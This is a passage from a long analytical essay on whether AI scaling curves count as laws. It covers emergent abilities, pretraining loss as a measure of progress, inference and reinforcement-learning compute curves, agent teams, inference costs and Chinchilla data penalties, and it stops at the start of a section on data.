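There is an older dispute about breakthrough tasks. In *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did little better than chance, while larger models did well. Such abilities would be impossible to forecast from small models, because there would be no trend to extend. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers, and that a different metric can make it disappear.

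For example, suppose a test requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If a model has the same chance p of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss on those tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
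| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its test score stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. A researcher who gave partial credit, or measured the probability of each correct token, would have anticipated the improvement.

Multiple-choice tests distort the trend in another way, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the best wrong answer 15% gets the question right. A better model might give the right answer 30% and a tempting wrong one 35%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it gets the question wrong.

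Later work supports Schaeffer's team only in part. According to Lourie and colleagues, a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but other breakthroughs have remained "stubbornly emergent", in the words of a 2025 paper by Rosie Zhao and colleagues. Even where the metric causes the jump, the ability may not arrive smoothly for users. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so a user may see no benefit until the model gets every line right. Schaeffer's argument is most useful to forecasters, who can look for smooth progress underneath a flat score.

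### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss predicts ability much better when all the models were trained on the same text. Several teams found that models with different numbers of parameters and training tokens tend to do equally well on downstream tasks if they have the same loss. In 2025 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues extended this finding to models with different architectures, training settings and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), as long as the pretraining data was the same. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and assume it in their work on small models.

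This fits with the finding that most tasks are unpredictable. The correspondence means that two models with the same loss will get about the same score. That is enough for a developer comparing two designs, since the design with the lower loss should also be the more capable one. But to predict the score of a model with a lower loss, a forecaster also needs to know the shape of the curve relating loss to score. All the models can lie on a single curve even if it has a bend that nobody could have foreseen.

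The condition about data is needed because loss is an average over many tokens, and different training data can improve predictions of different tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation. If a model's probability for those tokens rises from 5% to 50%, its loss on them falls by 2.3, but its overall loss falls by only 0.023. Another model could get the same overall improvement by becoming slightly better at spelling and punctuation.

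The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie's team compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as loss fell when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to have the advantage. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 but different curves when it was measured on code.

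Comparisons between companies are far from meeting the condition, because each company trains on its own mixture of data, and OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article on a Japanese news site, reports Kaplan's view that people can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values. Comparing the slopes also requires some care, because they depend on which kinds of text each company's training has come to favour.

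Different tokenizers also make losses hard to compare, because loss is an average *per token*. Suppose one model divides a program into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 1.00. A second model predicts the program equally well but uses longer tokens, so it divides the program into only 900. Its loss is 1.11, which looks 11% worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, but doesn't correct for differences in training data.

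A company's own models also fail to meet the condition if it changes its training data between generations. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the amount of code in the training mixture as an example of what developers adjust to get further gains. The correspondence therefore gives only limited support for comparing models released years apart.

### Pachocki's case for loss

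Pachocki nevertheless proposed loss as a common measure of progress. His argument starts from the fact that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, or one bit for a probability of one half and 3.3 bits for one in ten. Better predictions make the stored text shorter, so loss is the length of the compressed text in different units. To compress text about everything, a model has to learn the regularities behind it, such as how a program will behave or what usually follows from an argument. Pachocki describes the other methods of modern AI as mostly *harnessing* the intelligence that this training produces.

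To support the case, he published the losses of OpenAI's own models. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives three of the values. The other two columns are calculated from these values, and the last shows the typical (geometric mean) probability each model gave the correct token.

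| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

All three losses are far below the Chinchilla formula's floor of 1.69. They can be this low because the floor applies to a different mixture of text, and code is more predictable than most writing.

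The improvements look small next to the abilities that came with them. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) recounts from Pachocki's post that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT. The model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits loss with holding up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly every question right, but loss can keep falling as long as the model has more to learn about the text.

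But this evidence is a correlation within one company, over years in which nearly everything else about the models changed too. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss tracks the models' apparent usefulness, and would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's chart has dates there, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from scale. (The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.)

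*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with loss as a measure that Pachocki named in his post. Comparing companies is hard, loss is far removed from tests that people can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. It also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers.

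His examples use the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's own index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
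| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The table's loss values and Sonnet scores come from oaoage, whose articles are written by an AI model, so they are less certain than the four OpenAI scores. Those four also appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it, so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order.

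The table also contains some evidence for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss seems to be informative when the models being compared went through similar later training, and misleading otherwise. This is roughly what we should expect, because researchers established the correspondence for pretraining and not for everything a developer does afterwards.

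The gap between loss and ability lasted for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of the reasoning models introduced in 2024. Scores jumped once when these models arrived, and the models then improved two to three times as fast as others. The three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. Still, anyone who judged AI only by OpenAI's pretraining loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped.

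Kaplan also objects that a developer can raise a model's loss without making the model less capable, for example by changing how the model is trained. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. This hardly matters in ordinary research, where nobody gains from a high loss, but limits based on loss would give developers a reason to want one. Kaplan fears that such limits would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

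### How much progress does loss miss?

A few pairs of models can show that loss misses something, but not how much it misses on average. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this in November 2026 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. He collected 19 reasoning models with a known base model and an ECI score. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss himself, on text newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

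ECI = a + b·(loss) + c·(release date)

The constant c is how many more points a model scores than one with the same loss released a year earlier. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. By this estimate, scores at the same loss rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

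The fit was close, with an R² of 0.90, and small changes to the method made little difference. Larger changes, such as using models from a single developer, could affect the result more, though 52% still fell within the error bars of every variant. But 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the machine. The 52% also comes from dividing a trend among all 19 models by a trend among only the best ones, so it's not strictly the share of progress that happened outside pretraining. And the release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

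For a while, OpenAI's models improved at a fixed loss more than three times as fast as Ivanov estimates, gaining 22 points in the roughly 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. That gain includes the one-off jump from the arrival of reasoning models, whereas Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models. So the estimate may describe steady improvement reasonably well but fail badly when someone invents a new kind of training. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models, especially if their developers could no longer lower loss and put all their effort into other methods.

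### A test made of code

Mowshowitz reports a different doubt from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the measurement. The test text is code, which developers have emphasised more when training recent models. A recent model could therefore have a much lower loss on code without having improved as much at predicting other text.

Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. A model that did well on one generally did well on the others, and the 52% hardly changed with the choice of mixture. He concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

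This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't fully answer it. Losses on code and web text can be strongly correlated across models even if the loss on code has fallen twice as fast. Ivanov's result shows that either loss can be used to rank open-weight models and predict their scores, but not that OpenAI's curve would have the same shape on other text. Lourie's team found reversals between C4 and RedPajama when they switched the test text to code, which is a reason to take Ord's doubt seriously, although their models were much smaller.

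OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text. That would also help with two other uncertainties that Mowshowitz mentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, and it may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they are, which might explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact, and the models' recent results in mathematics make it hard to believe that only their coding improved.

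### Who predicted the abilities?

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to the chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen had made much the same point in 2020.

Taken literally, the remark is hard to dispute, though OpenAI came close to an exception in 2023. Its GPT-4 report describes a fairly accurate forecast of how often the model would solve problems from a programming test, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and predicted the success rate from compute, not loss. It also already had smaller models that could solve some of the problems. Nobody had a small model that could produce part of a groundbreaking mathematical result, which is probably why nobody marked 0.76 on the chart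 in advance.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post says he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, about the uncertainty of a coin toss, but there is no known reason why abilities should appear at that point. The prediction includes a loss but no specific ability, so almost any impressive result could count as confirming it. To make it testable, OpenAI would have to list particular tasks that today's models fail and commit to the list before a model reaches that loss.

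## Are the curves for inference compute and reinforcement learning scaling laws?

Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning or from reasoning at length, so developers plot the model's test score against the compute used. Some of these curves are close to scaling laws, though only for one model and one kind of problem, while others are a few points near a straight line.

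### The o1 charts

The best-known examples are two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, the company's first reasoning model. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), and the other against the compute o1 used to reason before it answered. In both, accuracy rises steadily along a logarithmic compute axis. OpenAI left the numbers off that axis, so readers can see that each step to the right multiplies the compute, but not the starting amount.

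OpenAI did not call either curve a law. It wrote that performance improves smoothly with both kinds of compute, and that the constraints on this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". Others have been less careful. Nvidia's "three scaling laws", for example, include both curves. Of the five checks for a claimed law, the charts clearly pass only one, which is naming the output. They give no amounts for the input, and they have no formula, stated range or test on new data.

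A straight line on such a chart is a log-linear curve, not a power law. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher, read the inference chart as showing accuracy rising from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times the compute. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Another tenfold increase would bring accuracy to 110%, so the line must flatten before then. Extending the line back to a tenth of the starting compute would give an accuracy of −10%, which is also impossible.

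A power law for the *failure* rate does not have this problem. If failures fell from 80% to 20% over the same hundredfold increase in compute, they would halve with each tenfold increase, and the next two tenfold increases would bring them to 10% and 5%. In the middle of the range, this curve gives an accuracy of 60% and the straight line gives 50%. AIME has only 15 questions, each worth nearly 7 percentage points, so a few data points would not be enough to tell the two curves apart, even though they lead to very different forecasts.

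### Many attempts at the same problem

A simpler way to spend inference compute is to let a model attempt the same problem many times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Monkeys*, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

Coverage rose greatly with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. But repetition can't help a model that has practically no chance of success. For example, none of the Pythia models, including one with 12 billion parameters, solved any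 competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

Making several attempts can also be cheap. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Brown and colleagues fitted the formula

log c ≈ a·k^b

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for one model on one task. Both constants are negative, so the logarithm shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. This is a proper formula with a clear input, output and range. Brown's team presented it as early evidence for inference scaling laws and acknowledged that it was less exact than the laws for training. On one set of formal proofs, some of the curves did not follow it closely. The errors they give also describe how well the formula fits the measured curves, which is an easier test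 than predicting new ones.

### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is odd here. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on Brown's data for the Pythia models and 128 mathematics problems. They found that failure fell exponentially on each individual problem and that the power law appeared only in the average over all the problems.

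A made-up test with 100 problems shows how this can happen. On each attempt, the model has a 30% chance of solving each of 70 problems, a 3% chance of solving each of 22 others, and a 0.3% chance of solving each of the remaining 8.

| Attempts per problem | Failure on the 70 easy problems | Failure on the 22 hard problems | Failure on the 8 very hard problems | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
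| 1 | 70% | 97% | 99.7% | 78% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 74% | 97% | 26% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 4.8% | 74% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The average failure rate falls by a factor of 3.0 between 1 and 10 attempts and by 3.7 between 10 and 100, which is close to a power law with an exponent of about a half. As the model solves one group of problems, a smaller and harder group comes to account for most of the remaining failures. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the failure rate falls by a factor of 18 because no harder group is left. A researcher who stopped at 100 attempts would have seen no sign of this faster fall.

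For the power law to continue, there must always be some still harder problems, in the right proportion. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that average failure falls as k^(−b) if the density of success rates near zero follows p^(b−1), and that under mild assumptions the reverse holds too. (Strictly, both their formula and Brown's concern the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

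This curve therefore has a known cause, which the laws for pretraining loss still lack. But that cause also makes the exponent depend on both the model and the test. In the example, removing the 8 hardest problems lowers average failure after 100 attempts from 7% to about 1% for the same model. A forecaster can therefore infer little about one benchmark from an exponent measured on another.

Knowing the cause also improves forecasts. Schaeffer's team estimated how success rates were spread over the problems and calculated the curve from that, instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data with a known answer, their method cut the error in the exponent by about a factor of ten. However, the hardest problems matter most and are the hardest to measure, since a problem that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts will usually show no successes in 10,000.

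This explanation depends on the attempts being independent, so it does not apply to the o1 chart, where the model reasons for longer within one attempt and each step builds on the last.

### Finding the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives a correct answer, but someone still has to identify that answer. A proof checker does this automatically for formal proofs. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown's team tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the biggest gain from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer can't pick out a correct one that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

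Software tests are imperfect checkers. Brown's team found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. On the competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

Choosing better among a model's answers raises its score. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scorer ranked 1,000 answers. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The contest's own grading made this possible by picking out the programs that worked, but few real tasks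 have a grader like that.

### An S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

The most careful study of RL compute is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The team, mostly from Meta and several universities, used over 400,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model tried each problem 16 times, a program checked the final answers, and the training rewarded correct attempts. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that it had kept out of training, and it fitted

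R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute in GPU-hours, R is the pass rate and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Well beyond C_mid, it has almost the same shape as a power law approaching a ceiling, much as pretraining loss approaches a floor.

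The choice of formula strongly affected the predicted ceiling. For the longest run, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data gave 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% and left the S-shaped curve's ceiling unchanged. When the team continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 65%.

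That was a real prediction and it came true, but it was fairly easy to make. With the constants that Khatri and colleagues give for this run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours. Doubling the compute brought it to 98%, which raised its score by at most 3 percentage points. The team made a similar forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 hours, and that model had made about 90% of its possible gain before the forecast began. These tests show that the team could predict where a run would level off once it had begun to do so. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000 in compute.

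Khatri and colleagues also state that the formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. In these experiments, more compute meant going through the same problems again. The ceiling therefore applies to one recipe, not to RL in general. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model write longer answers raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, and the larger model had a ceiling of 71%. Using more precise numbers in the model's final calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one early setup, but hardly affected the ceiling of the finished recipe. Three repeat runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

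This curve does better on the five checks than any other RL or inference curve here. It has a measured input, a defined output, constants with an error margin, a stated range and a test on later data. Its weakness is the output, because the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In training runs with small batches, the pass rate on those 1,000 problems kept rising while scores on outside tests stagnated. A developer can use the curve to compare recipes, but a forecaster can't use it to predict how much RL will add to a model's ability in law or biology.

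### Teams of agents

Developers also use inference compute to run many copies of a model as a team. Several recent papers propose scaling laws for such teams, which shows how broadly the term can be used.

*AIRA_2* (2026), about AI agents that do AI research, gives what it calls a "simple scaling law" for the score as a function of the number of agents and the time they work. The formula was chosen so that the score must approach 100 with enough agents or enough time. Fitting it to data therefore can't reveal a lower ceiling. In Khatri's experiment, the power law also had a ceiling of 100%, and that ceiling was wrong.

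Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, come much closer to a law in the strict sense. Their output is effective team size, the number of fully independent agents that a team of N is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + c·(N − 1)·N^(−β))

The constant c reflects how much the agents' answers resemble each other, and β how quickly the resemblance fades as the team grows. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. When fitted to teams of up to five agents, the formula predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%, while a power law was off by at least 31%. When copies of one 7-billion-parameter model debated hard arithmetic problems, they mostly talked each other into the same answer. The value of c was 0.57, so even an unlimited number of agents would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

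This passes all five checks, but only within a narrow range of mostly small models. Also, effective team size measures how varied the answers are, not how many are correct.

When researchers measure task performance instead, the regularity gets much weaker. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same prompts, tools and compute. Compared with a single agent, the teams' results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task where each step depended on the one before. The paper's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in data it was not fitted to. It did pick the best arrangement in 87% of new cases, so it is useful for choosing a design but predicts poorly how well that design will work.

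Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that performance does not rise steadily as identical agents join a team, because coordination overhead reduces the gains. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing different models helps. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports the same, although even mixed teams had diminishing returns in its experiments. These results do not support a general law that adding agents increases ability.

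### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

RL and longer reasoning arrived in the same models at about the same time, so it is hard to say which caused the jump in ability. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate their effects using Epoch AI's benchmark data for two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the model people call Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built 3.7, a reasoning model, from 3.6.

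He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths, then looked at how far the older model fell below that line at its own, much shorter length. He attributed this gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
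| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This evidence comes from one pair of models, and it is a guess that the newer was built from the older. Two of Epoch AI's own researchers had earlier credited RL with about half of the gain. They compared the older model with the newer one with reasoning switched off, but Ord points out that the newer model's answers were still about twice as long.

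It is also hard to divide the credit between RL and longer reasoning, because RL taught the model to use the longer reasoning, which in Ord's data ran to about 30 times the length of the older model's answers. *T1* (2025) shows the same dependence in an open model with 32 billion parameters, where more RL steps increased the gains from longer reasoning. Ord agrees that RL unlocks these gains, but points out that the developer then has to pay for the longer reasoning every time the model is used.

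In *How well does RL scale* (2025), Ord compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute appeared to raise accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the RL compute. Ord found the later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 broadly consistent with this.

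The 10,000 figure depends heavily on how one reads the chart. If the readings of 33 and 66 are exact, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the compute. The calculation also treats both curves as straight lines over a range where both must bend.

### What the slope can and cannot show

Epoch AI's reply also criticizes the data, which are a few points on an axis without numbers. Epoch AI argues that better algorithms can change the slope, too. In Khatri's experiments, the curve for the best recipe was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, a standard RL method, although the experiments were at far smaller scales than o1. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently in 2024, when RL was a small part of the cost of training.

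Readers of Ord's essay raised two further objections. The first was that RL raises the score at which longer reasoning stops helping. A weaker model may never reach that score, however long it reasons, so comparing slopes below it misses the main reason to do RL. The second was to Ord's explanation that RL extracts far less information per unit of compute than pretraining does. If RL were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would shift to the right but keep the same slope.

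Ord accepted the point about the slope and replied with a better explanation. During the training of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens. If answers grow in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute gives only 10 times the steps. That alone halves the slope on a logarithmic axis. A possible remedy is to stop the answers from growing so much. If this is right, the shallow slope on the o1 chart came partly from how OpenAI trained the model and isn't a fixed property of RL.

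Ord's practical warning doesn't depend on the exact slope. RL compute could grow quickly at first because it started small. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and at that level a tenfold increase raises the total by about a third. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI likewise expected RL compute growth to slow to the rate for training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

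Ord concluded from this that AI companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, though he later conceded that he had worded this more strongly than he intended. His conclusion also relied on his view that the growth of pretraining had stalled, which looks less certain now that OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster.

### Paying once or paying on every use

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. Suppose a company can get the same improvement either by spending $100 million on more RL or by letting the model reason for longer, which raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 10 cents. Longer reasoning would cost an extra $9 million for 100 million answers, which is less than the RL would cost, but an extra $9 billion for 100 billion answers.

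Ord thinks the source of the gains matters so much because having more customers lowers the training cost per customer but not the cost of each answer. In the discussion under his essay, he guessed that most consumers would pay at most about $10 a day for AI in the near future, around ten times what many subscribers paid then, though he said it might reach $30. Another participant expected people to pay much more for models that could do longer and more valuable work. That seems more likely for companies that buy programming work than for people asking about recipes.

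Inference costs also fall. Developers can record a strong model's reasoning on hard problems and train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. Newer models also reach the same answers with less reasoning. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months.

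Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. But Epoch AI warns that small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so these figures may overstate the savings.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, questions whether rising inference bills show what Ord fears. A model naturally uses more compute on a ten-hour job than on a ten-minute one, just as a person would need more paid hours. Redwood counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises *relative to what a person would charge for the same task*. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was not of this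 kind, but the essay illustrated the idea with invented data.

A later analysis from Redwood Research used real data from METR's time-horizon tests. On tasks near the limit of each model's ability, the leading models' successful attempts cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share had not risen as the models improved. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap. The 3% figure is less certain than the lack of a trend, because the costs are estimated from token counts and list prices, and models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them.

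Ord and Redwood largely measure different things. Longer reasoning can account for most of the gain on a fixed set of exam questions even while AI remains far cheaper than people on the jobs it can do. Redwood's comparison of AI and human costs is more useful for forecasting, because an employer deciding whether to automate a job compares the cost of running the model with a salary. That comparison would start to support Ord if new models could complete longer tasks only at a rising share of the human cost, such as 10%, then 30%, then 100%.

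## What do the curves for data show, and how are they misread?

A curve of loss against compute doesn't show how much text pretraining needs. Researchers who draw such a curve from the Chinchilla formula assume that the developer increases parameters and training tokens in the proportion that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute. Anyone who extends the curve to 10,000 times as much compute is therefore also assuming about 100 times as much text.

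### Ten times the compute with no new text

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, its size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.083 and its data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163.

Suppose the developer gets ten times the compute but processes no more tokens, so the model becomes ten times larger. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34 ≈ 2.19, and the data penalty does not change. If parameters and tokens each grow by √10 ≈ 3.16 instead, the size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.17 ≈ 1.48 and the data penalty by a factor of 10^0.14 ≈ 1.38.

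| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss (from unrounded values) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.201 | −18% |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.175 | −29% |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 0.163 | −34% |

Another tenfold increase in parameters alone would remove only 10% of the remaining reducible loss.

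The effect of the missing data depends heavily on the constants. With the refitted values from *Chinchilla Scaling*, the data penalty starts at only 0.075, the 18% becomes 29%, and the 29% becomes 34%. Both versions also apply the formula well beyond the range of models it was fitted to, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. The example is therefore more useful for showing how the formula works than for predicting what a developer would get.

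### Four meanings of "data"

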